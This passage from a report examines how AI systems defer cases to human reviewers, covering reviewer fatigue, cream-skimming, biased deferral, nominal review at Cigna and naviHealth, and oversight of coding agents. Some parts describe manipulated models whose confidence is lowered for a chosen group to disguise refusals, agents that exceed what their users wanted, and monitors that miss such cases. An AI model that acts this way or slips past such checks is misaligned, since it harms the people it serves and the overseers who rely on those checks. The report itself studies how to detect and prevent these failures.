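| 90% | 200 | 48 | 2 | 36 | 45 |
| 95% | 400 | 64 | 1 | 32 | 48 |
| Defer everything | 1,000 | 76 | 0.4 | 18 | 32 |

(The minutes are for one reviewer; two reviewers have twice as long for each case.)

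With one reviewer, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% doubles the number of deferred cases and sends 16 more errors to review, but the reviewer catches four fewer errors. Deferring everything catches no more errors than deferring the 40 most doubtful cases. With two reviewers, the best threshold in the table rises from 90% to 95%. If a deployer cut its team from two reviewers to one without changing the threshold, it would catch 32 errors instead of 48, and its deferral rate would stay at 40%.

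The decline depends on reviewers dividing their time equally among cases. A reviewer could avoid it by spending longer on the riskiest cases and ignoring the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo show that as the queue grows, it is rational for reviewers to check only the riskier AI outputs, and to check even those less thoroughly. But the reviewer is then applying a second threshold that isn't in the system's settings. U.S. Bank's investigators did this with the wire transfers, and the bank had no written procedure for choosing among them until the OCC asked about it in April 2014.

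Hurried checks can also create more work than they save, because missed errors have to be fixed later. Suppose an employee takes 10 minutes to handle a case without AI. Checking an AI draft takes 4 minutes, and 10% of checked drafts contain an error that later takes 50 minutes to fix. The average is then 9 minutes per case, 1 minute less than without AI. If the reviewer cuts the check to 2 minutes and twice as many errors get through, the average rises to 12 minutes. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI can make an overloaded team's workload manageable only if checking and later repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand.

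### Research on busy and tired reviewers

Several papers from 2026 calculate how deferral should change with the reviewers' workload. Saketos and colleagues add the delay that each extra case causes for later ones to the cost of deferral. In the refund example, $4 of delay per extra case would lower the threshold from 90% to 80%, just as doubling the cost of a review did. In simulations with 50,000 medical questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when the expert could finish each question before the next one arrived, but it was essential when the expert worked more slowly.

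Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, consider an AI that sometimes becomes less reliable, for example because fraudsters change their methods. They prove that the best policy sends fewer cases to humans as the backlog grows and more when the AI gets worse. These two adjustments conflict when the AI gets worse during a busy period. They also find a limit beyond which no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. A deployer past that limit has to add reviewers or take on fewer cases, because changing the threshold won't be enough.

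Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied reviewer fatigue by testing a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. The test used 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult, and a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability drops by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

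| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was the worse choice in all three cases, but Turan points out that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The failure rates were also high partly because the actions were difficult and the guard judged them poorly. The results are stronger evidence that the safest share to review can be below 100% than that it is near 64%.

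In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a system to account for a reviewer's fatigue by counting the cases it has already sent to that person. They compared it with four existing methods on four sets of images, again with simulated people, who first warm up and then tire. Averaged over all deferral rates, its accuracy on the largest set was 74.0%, against 71.0% for the best existing method. On the other sets, the gain was between about 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points.

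The benefit depended on how fast people tired. When the researchers trained every method for a specific fatigue pattern, the new system led by 0.8 points with a person who stayed alert and by 5.0 points with one who tired rapidly. As a real example of fatigue, Zhang and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The researchers' system also did best when the simulated person followed that pattern.

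Mou and colleagues, whose system tracks a person's recent accuracy, came closer to testing real behaviour. Besides running simulations, they replayed the answers three people gave when labelling 200 images each. Their system was more accurate than standard learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, it deferred less as the radiologist tired during the day, while the standard method deferred at an almost constant rate.

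Mou and colleagues warn that deferring less to a tired reviewer reduces human oversight when it may be needed, if the AI is also making mistakes. A system that rarely defers may also fail to detect that the reviewer has recovered, because it measures the reviewer's accuracy only on deferred cases. A deployer with a commercial reason to defer less could also cite research on fatigue as justification, even when a break or another reviewer would be better for customers. Most of these models treat the number of reviewers as fixed, so they find the best threshold for a team but don't test whether the team is large enough.

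### Choosing the staff first or the error first

A deployer can decide how many reviewers to employ and then set the threshold to fit that number. In the refund example, a shop that decides to employ one reviewer would pick the 90% threshold. The reviewer catches 36 of the 76 errors, and the other 40 reach customers.

The shop could instead start from the number of errors it is willing to let through. If it allows at most 30 a day, it has to hire a second reviewer, because one is not enough at any threshold in the table. With two reviewers and a threshold of 95%, 28 errors get through. These approaches correspond to the bounded abstention and bounded improvement models, but in those models, reviewers are equally careful however many cases they receive.

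Setting the threshold by the number of available reviewers is sometimes reasonable. A small hospital may be unable to find a second radiologist this year, even if it wants a lower error rate. It can still estimate how many errors its threshold will let through, have a named person accept that number, and report it to its regulator. Setting the threshold from a tolerable error rate also has a weakness, because a deployer can work out what error rate its present staff can achieve and then declare that rate tolerable.

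Both approaches also require an accurate estimate of how many cases a reviewer can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes using operating records to plot errors against daily workload for each type of task, then keeping the workload safely below the point where errors start to rise. Auditors would then periodically insert known errors into the queue to check whether reviewers still catch them. This method is more informative than a productivity target, which shows how many cases reviewers can close but not how many they can examine properly.

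The two approaches can lead to the same threshold, so an auditor would need to see how the deployer arrived at it.

| Record | If staffing came first | If the tolerable error came first |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the threshold | The number of cases the team can review | An error limit with an earlier date than the threshold |
| Deferred cases per month | Steady while incoming cases increase | Change with the number and difficulty of incoming cases |
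| Requests for more reviewers | Managers refuse them or don't reply | Managers compare them with forecasts of deferred cases |
| Tests just outside the threshold | Poor results change nothing | Poor results lead to a new threshold or more staff |

No single document is enough to show how a threshold was set. In 2008 and 2010, U.S. Bank gave the OCC papers showing monthly alert targets and the results of its below-threshold tests, but it did not disclose that staffing had determined the limits. The 2012 minutes recorded a false reason for ending the tests. The memos asking for more investigators, and the lack of a reply, were much better evidence.

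After February 2013, an auditor who checked only the settings for the scored alerts would have seen a score threshold, which is what regulators wanted. The auditor would have had reason to doubt it after seeing the monthly totals, which stayed close to the old cap of 500. To resolve that doubt, the auditor would have needed the working papers showing how the bank chose the score.

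## Keeping the easy cases and sending unwanted people away

A deferral rate shows what share of cases an AI passes to humans, but not which ones. Two shops might both defer 20% of their conversations, one because those customers need an employee's judgement and the other because those customers cost too much to serve. *Cream-skimming* means selecting the easy or profitable cases and leaving the rest to others. Health economists have studied it for decades because a hospital that receives the same payment for every patient earns most from those who need the least care.

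### Creaming, skimping and dumping

*Creaming, Skimping and Dumping* (Ellis, 1998) models two healthcare providers that compete for patients. A University of Bristol summary lists three strategies a provider might adopt. Each has a counterpart in an AI that serves customers.

| Strategy | What the healthcare provider does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Creaming | Gives low-cost patients more services than they need | Gives easy customers extra attention, such as a discount code, so that they return |
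| Skimping | Gives high-cost patients fewer services than they need | Keeps a difficult case but gives it a short, standard answer |
| Dumping | Avoids high-cost patients | Passes a difficult case to a slow queue or to another organisation |

In Ellis's model, how much care providers give depends on how they are paid. Providers reimbursed for their costs give every patient too many services. Providers that receive a fixed payment per patient give too many services to mildly ill patients and too few to severely ill ones. If they dump severely ill patients, they also skimp on them.

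A fee per resolution is a fixed payment too. Suppose an easy question costs the vendor 10 cents in computing, while a complaint about two lost parcels costs $1.50. With a fee of $0.99, the vendor makes 89 cents on the question and loses 51 cents on the complaint. It could dump the complaint on an employee and earn nothing. Or it could skimp by sending a standard reply for 10 cents and collecting the fee if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Skimping pays better than dumping if more than about one customer in ten does so.

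The earlier result that a vendor paid per resolution always prefers an attempt to a handover assumed that failed attempts were free. Once computing costs matter, the same fee can lead the AI to defer too little on most cases and too much on those that take the most work.

Handing a hard case to a person is often the right decision. It becomes dumping when the AI hands over the case because the case is expensive to handle, regardless of whether the person can do any better.

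*Custom-made healthcare* (Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues, 2014) measured under-treatment in a laboratory. In Montreal, 23 students of medicine and related subjects played doctors and chose how many services, from 0 to 10, to give each of 36 imaginary patients. They received a fee for each service for half of the patients and a fixed payment per patient for the other half. The patients' benefit became a real donation to a health charity. One type of patient gained most from five services, which earned the charity 10 units. When the fixed payment for that patient was 12 units, a doctor kept 9.50 after providing all five services and the full 12 after providing none.

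Patients received too many services when the doctor was paid fees and too few when the doctor was paid a fixed amount. On average, the first group received more than twice as many as the second. About half of the students acted to maximise profit, and few consistently put patients first. When the researchers cut the fixed payment by 20%, the students did not reduce care further. This fits the incentives, since each extra service still cost the doctor the same amount.

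The group was small and its patients could not complain or leave. The students also had to accept everyone on the list, so the experiment shows what can happen when dumping is impossible. If a regulator capped an AI's deferrals, difficult customers might likewise get worse answers instead of longer waits.

The students adjusted their care to each patient's payment, but evidence on whether real doctors do so is mixed. Keser and colleagues cite German studies in which privately insured patients, who bring in more money, waited less for appointments, and American studies in which doctors mostly adapted to the overall mix of their patients. Treating every patient differently takes a doctor effort, but software can do it easily if it has data on how much each customer is worth.

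### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. Analysts adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. Supporters expected these report cards to help patients find good surgeons and push the others to improve. But a surgeon could also get a better score by declining to operate on patients who were likely to die.

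Several studies of New York found dramatic improvements in the quality of care, but they looked only at people who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on falls even if nobody's surgery improves.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) avoided this problem by following all heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons could not select this group, because a heart attack generally puts the patient in hospital whether or not report cards exist. Most bypass operations, by contrast, are planned, and a surgeon can refuse them. The study used national data on elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 and compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states.

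After the report cards appeared, surgeons performed more bypass operations in total, with more on healthier patients and fewer on sicker ones. According to a summary by the University of Bristol, hospitals instead gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Patients and hospitals became better matched, but overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their comparison assumes that no other trend specific to the two states explains the change.

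Doctors gave similar accounts. In one survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on doctors' decisions.

Why did adjusting for illness not prevent this? Dranove and colleagues give several reasons, which also apply to AI.

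A surgeon knows things about a patient that are not in the data, such as how severe the patient's diabetes is when the data record only the diagnosis. A deployer has a similar advantage because it sees the AI's confidence score for each case. An outsider who adjusts for order size and complaint type will miss part of the information in that score.

A weak surgeon also looks almost as good as a strong one when both operate on healthy patients. Suppose one vendor's AI gets 99% of simple cases and 90% of complex ones right, while a competitor's gets 98% and 70%. The better AI is 94.5% accurate if it keeps equal numbers of each, but the competitor can advertise 98% if its AI keeps only simple cases.

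Finally, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, so a cautious surgeon may avoid risky patients even if the risk adjustment is correct on average. In the same way, a deployer might send any case that could make the news to a human, however likely its AI is to get it right.

### How selection changes both records

When an AI hands its hardest cases to employees, its accuracy rises and theirs falls, even if neither has changed in skill. In this invented example, a shop receives 1,600 simple requests and 400 difficult ones. The AI is right on 98% of the simple requests and 80% of the difficult ones. Employees are right on 99% and 90%, and need 4 minutes for a simple request and 15 for a difficult one. The AI always keeps 1,000 requests, so the deferral rate is 50% in every row.

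| Difficult requests the AI keeps | AI's accuracy | Employees' accuracy | Employees' minutes per request | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (shared at random) | 94.4% | 97.2% | 6.2 | 84 |
| 100 | 96.2% | 96.3% | 7.3 | 75 |
| 0 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 8.4 | 66 |

Here the selection is good for customers, since total errors fall from 84 to 66. But a manager might compare the AI's 98.0% accuracy with the employees' 95.4% and let the AI handle everything. The AI would then make 112 errors on the 2,000 requests, twice as many as the 56 that employees would make if they handled them all. In this example of *Simpson's paradox*, employees are more accurate on both types of request, but their record looks worse because they handle all the difficult ones.

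The employees also appear to have slowed down, because their 1,000 requests now take 35% more time than when the shop assigned requests at random. If the shop keeps its old target for requests per hour, employees will have to rush the cases that most need care.

They might then get only 80% of the difficult requests right. Total errors would rise to 106, which is worse than sharing requests at random, while the AI's accuracy would still be 98.0%. The AI's accuracy can therefore be the same whether deferral helps customers or sends people work they can't handle. To tell the difference, the shop has to follow all 2,000 requests, whoever handled them, as Dranove and colleagues followed all heart attack patients.

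A fair comparison would give the AI and the employees the same mix of requests. On the shop's full mix, the AI's error rate would be 5.6% and the employees' 2.8%. But if the AI keeps no difficult requests, the shop has no recent data on how well the AI handles them and would have to test it on a sample.

### When confidence works less well for some groups

Selection can also harm particular groups unintentionally. For example, the AI may defer too few of a group's cases because it is confident in its mistakes.

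*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets, in each of which the model had learned a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses fluid in patients who have no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

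As the models deferred more cases, their average accuracy on the cases they kept rose in all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy (the "worst group") usually gained less. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. When the model sorted photographs by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as deferrals increased.

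An example with invented numbers shows how deferring low-confidence cases can lower a model's accuracy on the cases it keeps. Suppose a model is right about 60 of the 100 people in a group and wrong about the other 40. It has low confidence in 40 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. If it defers those 50 cases, it keeps 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls from 60% on the whole group to 40% on the cases it keeps. The group may still be better off overall because human reviewers can now correct 10 of the errors, but the other 30 go through without review.

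A higher threshold is therefore a poor remedy for a model that is confidently wrong about a group. When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any deferral, deferring more cases improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and they often do not.

The opposite problem is that the AI defers too many of a group's cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this using a hypothetical British lender. Past discrimination can leave some applicants with thin or incomplete credit histories, so the model is less certain about them. If the lender passes uncertain cases to loan officers without the model's prediction, these applicants wait longer, and the decision depends more on which officer they get. Two people who are equally likely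 to repay may therefore go through different processes.

Unequal deferral rates alone do not prove that a system is unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that predict how pupils will answer questions. The models deferred about 20% of predictions overall. The rate was 19–22% for each gender, but it ranged from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. The paper does not treat the age gap as unfair, because no group had more deferrals than the difficulty of its cases would explain. Whether a gap matters also depends on how much deferral harms the person, since a loan applicant might lose a house while a pupil might not be affected at all.

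Sargeant and colleagues argue that the lender's rule could amount to *indirect discrimination* under Britain's Equality Act 2010. An applicant would have to identify a rule that applies to everyone, such as a deferral threshold, and show that it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The article argues that a slower and less consistent process is enough of a disadvantage. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing wrongful refusals.

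To succeed, the lender would need evidence that its loan officers reduce errors. It would also have to explain why it did not use a less discriminatory method, such as recalibrating the model or setting a separate threshold for each group. The applicant's case would be stronger if the uncertainty came from poor calibration that the lender could have corrected.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show loan officers every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. This keeps all applicants in the same process, but an officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved. They cite research in which most human overrides did no better than chance or favoured people who already had an advantage. They conclude that flags are legally safer than withholding predictions, but their effect on the quality of decisions is uncertain.

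British public bodies also have a duty to look for such problems. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof of bias. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate, so a lender could use a threshold for years without counting how often it defers applicants from each group.

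Researchers have also built fairness into the deferral rule. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing model so that it meets set limits on both unfairness and deferral. In their tests, a moderate amount of deferral was enough to avoid the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) proposes a system that can also flag a confident prediction if it looks unfair compared with the outcomes of similar people. The human reviewer receives an explanation of the concern and can judge whether it is justified. Such a system catches some confident errors that an ordinary threshold misses, but it may also send more members of a disadvantaged group into a slow queue.

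### Deferral as a disguised refusal

A company that does not want to serve someone can defer the case and wait for the person to give up. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves 700 and refuses 300, a refusal rate of 30%. It could instead refuse 50 and send the other 250 to a review that takes six weeks and demands extra documents. If 220 of them withdraw, 20 get a loan and 10 are refused, the refusal rate falls to 6%, although the share of applicants who get a loan rises only from 70% to 72%.

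*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models this difference in interests. An organisation accepts, rejects or defers applicants, who can spend money to make their applications look better. Applicants gain only if the organisation accepts them, so a deferral is worth no more to them than a rejection. The organisation is never worse off for having the option to defer, because it can choose not to use it. Deferral can also deter unqualified applicants, because they have to fake more to get accepted.

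But deferral can also burden qualified people. In the paper's worked example, applicants have scores from −2 to 2, and everyone above zero is qualified. If a deferral costs the organisation less than half as much as an error, and faking is fairly expensive, the organisation does best by setting a high bar for acceptance. Qualified applicants who fall short of this bar then also have to embellish their applications. According to the paper's formulas, they lose an average of a third of what acceptance is worth to them by doing so. Without deferral, they would lose nothing.

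A lender that wanted to deter particular people could also make its AI appear unsure about them. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) show that this is technically possible by altering models so that confidence fell for a chosen group while the answers stayed almost entirely the same. The lender could then claim that it was just being cautious.

*Expected calibration error* reveals the change, which a test of accuracy would not, because accuracy depends only on whether the model's preferred answer is right. To calculate the error, an auditor sorts predictions into bands by confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. The table shows three of the tests.

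| What the model predicts | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Gap in the affected band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower will repay | 2.2% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 8.4% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
| A person's age group, from a photograph | 22.9% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |

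In the credit test, the targets were people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The altered model was correct for 93.7% of them, slightly more than for all borrowers, although its stated confidence was often low enough to suggest guessing.

The lender in the paper is hypothetical, and the experiments on people's data used public datasets. The paper shows that a company could disguise refusals this way, but does not measure how often companies do.

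### Checking confidence without seeing the model

An auditor could detect this manipulation by comparing confidence with accuracy, but a lender may not want to reveal its model. It could also give the auditor invented scores. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that deals with both problems:

1. The auditor chooses a reference dataset of people whose outcomes are already known, and announces the largest calibration gap it will accept.
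2. The lender makes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This works like a sealed envelope, in that the lender cannot change the contents afterwards and the auditor cannot read them.
3. The lender runs the model on every record and supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the scores really came from the committed model without revealing how the model works.
4. The software sorts the predictions into confidence bands and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The proof covers these calculations too.
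5. The auditor learns only whether every band is within the accepted gap.

For example, suppose 100 applicants fall in the band around 60% confidence, so the model should be right about roughly 60 of them. If the lender has lowered the model's confidence for 40 of these applicants, and the model is right about 38 of those 40 and 36 of the other 60, it is right about 74 in total. Its accuracy in this band is then 14 percentage points higher than it should be.

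The audit needs both the calibration check and the proof. A proof alone would not expose the lender, because the altered model really produces those low scores, and the lender could get past a calibration check alone by submitting false scores.

The auditor also has to decide how large a gap to accept, since even unaltered models are rarely perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the limit on the average error could be between 0.01 and 0.03. At 0.03, the altered credit model would pass with an average error of 0.029, because the targets are too few to affect the average much, though the gap of 0.114 in their own band is easy to see. The unaltered age model would fail at the same limit, with an error of 0.067.

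Checking each band separately requires more data. With 100 people in a band around 60% confidence, chance alone often shifts the measured accuracy by five percentage points. To measure accuracy to within about three points, the auditor would need roughly 1,000 people in that band.

The time a proof takes depends heavily on the size of the model. On a laptop, the proof for the credit model took 0.42 seconds per record, or about an hour for the 9,000 records in the reference dataset. The proof for the age model took an estimated 333 seconds per photograph, or about 18 days for its 4,741 photographs. The language models that answer customers are much larger than the age model, so the method is currently more practical for credit scoring than for customer service.

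The reference data must also include enough people from the affected group. In the experiments, removing more of the targeted people from the data made the manipulation much harder to detect. An auditor therefore has to anticipate which groups a lender might want to avoid. Letting the lender supply the data would be cheaper, but the auditor would then have to trust the lender not to leave those people out.

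A milder manipulation is harder to detect but less useful to the lender. The targets' scores overlap more with everyone else's, so no threshold can cleanly separate them.

Poor calibration can have an innocent cause, such as too little data on a group, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of misconduct. The effect on applicants is the same whether or not the poor calibration is deliberate. If Sargeant and colleagues are right, an applicant claiming indirect discrimination in Britain would not have to prove that the lender intended it.

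The audit checks the model's confidence scores, but not what the lender does with them. A lender could leave every score accurate and write a rule that sends the same applicants to manual review, or assign only one employee to their queue. The lender would pass the calibration audit, and the applicants would still wait six weeks.

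## Human review in name only

Sending a case to a person helps the customer only if that person can change the outcome. In *nominal review*, a person is officially assigned to review the case but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. This lets a deployer report a high deferral rate while the AI in effect decides every case.

In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the threshold based on all costs sends 4,000 of them to reviewers, and 140 errors reach customers. If the reviewers approve whatever the AI proposes, the deferral rate is still 40%, but 770 errors reach customers, the same number as if the AI had kept every case.

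To change a result, a reviewer needs:

- enough time to examine the case, which a short-staffed team may not have
- the underlying records, and not just the AI's conclusion
- the authority to reverse the AI's decision
- no penalty for disagreeing, whether through pay, targets or discipline

A review can be nominal if the reviewer lacks even one of these. For example, a doctor with full authority to overrule the software cannot use that authority in one second.

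### Cigna's bulk denials

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The two outlets based this on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

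The system, PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. Software flags claims that don't match the list. According to the former employees, a company doctor then signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 70 doctors for the two months.

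The savings came partly from making reviews cheaper. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small bills. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Those denials would have lost money if each had needed an ordinary review. Nominal review therefore weakened a safeguard and also made it profitable to refuse claims that Cigna used to pay.

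Cigna also had little reason to expect that patients would challenge its mistakes. In one document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test and lost when a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case. He won seven months after the test, when an independent reviewer found it medically necessary.

Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. ProPublica does not report that Cigna penalized slow doctors, so the evidence that doctors lacked time and information is stronger than the evidence that they faced a penalty.

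Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that manual reviews would add to the cost of medicine.

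Muney's argument is reasonable for claims that no fact about the patient could justify. But a doctor's review is in large part meant to identify unusual patients, and a fixed list can't be used to do that.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna used PXDX to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" and that the company's decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. The court has dismissed some of the patients' legal claims.

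Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027 and has not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

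### The naviHealth prediction

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer gains when a patient uses less care, as English fundholders did. Nursing facility stays after hospital discharge are among the larger expenses.

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. Its nH Predict software uses data on similar past patients to estimate how long a patient will stay. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes internal documents obtained by the news outlet STAT. They set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1%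 is less than five hours. A target for the average of many patients would be looser, because short stays could balance long ones.

If this account is right, naviHealth's staff could have had the time, records and authority to disagree with the software and still have had good reason not to.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. According to the company, only these physicians deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

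The company says that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, and that they remain responsible for the schedule. An earlier review gives the physician an earlier opportunity to end coverage, so the tool may influence when a denial can happen even if no physician sees the prediction and it has no effect on the medical judgement.

Official inquiries have documented a rise in denials but not its cause. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. In one test, an automated model led to faster handling and more denials. In its minutes, the company attributed the additional denials to evidence missed by the original reviewers.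 The report calls the data troubling whether the decisions came from predictive technology or human discretion.

In July 2026, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about new figures from the health department's inspector general, which showed that the company had reversed 99.7% of the denials of nursing facility admission that patients or their providers appealed. The senators acknowledged that the insurers said humans had to make all final denials, but wrote that employees "may have been pressured" to follow the software's recommendations.

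The 99.7% figure suggests that many of the initial denials were poor decisions, but it is weak evidence against nH Predict. The figure comes from requests for admission in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for such requests in May 2023. Patients with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal.

Selection is an even bigger problem for the "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict. Potter traces it to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but only about 0.2% appealed. If the 0.2% is a share of patients denied coverage, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody can infer from those 20 appeals how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

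The lawsuit began in Minnesota in November 2023. The judge dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the question is whether they did. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) cites an earlier statement from a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, that the company does not use the tool to make coverage determinations.

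The 9 March *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later, but it required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about these stays. These documents could show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with the prediction. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the tool's source code.

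In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and noted that the court had not certified a class. In a May order amending the schedule (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may change because the court told both sides to propose new deadlines in a September scheduling order (2026).

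### When an AI agent asks for permission

A user asked to approve an AI agent's actions can usually refuse without penalty, but the main risk is that the user stops reading the requests. In *Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about its coding agent, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and warns that over time people pay less attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether the user is really checking the requests, because most of the actions may be fine. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 20 of the actions would do damage. A careful user might refuse 70 requests, including all 20 harmful ones. A careless user who refuses 70 at random would have the same 93% approval rate but would typically stop only one or two of the harmful actions.

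Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, looked at how people supervise the same agent. New users let it act without asking for approval each time in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people who distrust the agent may also stop using it, leaving a more trusting group of experienced users.

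The agent also stops without being told to. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions can reveal a misunderstanding before it causes harm, but they do not protect the user when the agent is confident and wrong.

Default settings matter because many users never change them. When Anthropic published the March post, Claude Code by default required the user's approval before it ran commands or changed files. Auto mode was an alternative in which another AI model blocked actions it classified as dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic presents auto mode as safer than no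 checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, recommends default permissions that depend partly on whether the user can undo a mistake. In folders with version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, the agent can edit without asking. In other folders, it starts with read-only permission.

When companies that sell agents choose these defaults, they want few interruptions, because an agent that keeps stopping is less useful and customers may switch to another. They also want few accidents, which damage their reputation and may lead to claims against them. A good default meets both goals by having the agent ask a human only about actions that could do serious harm.

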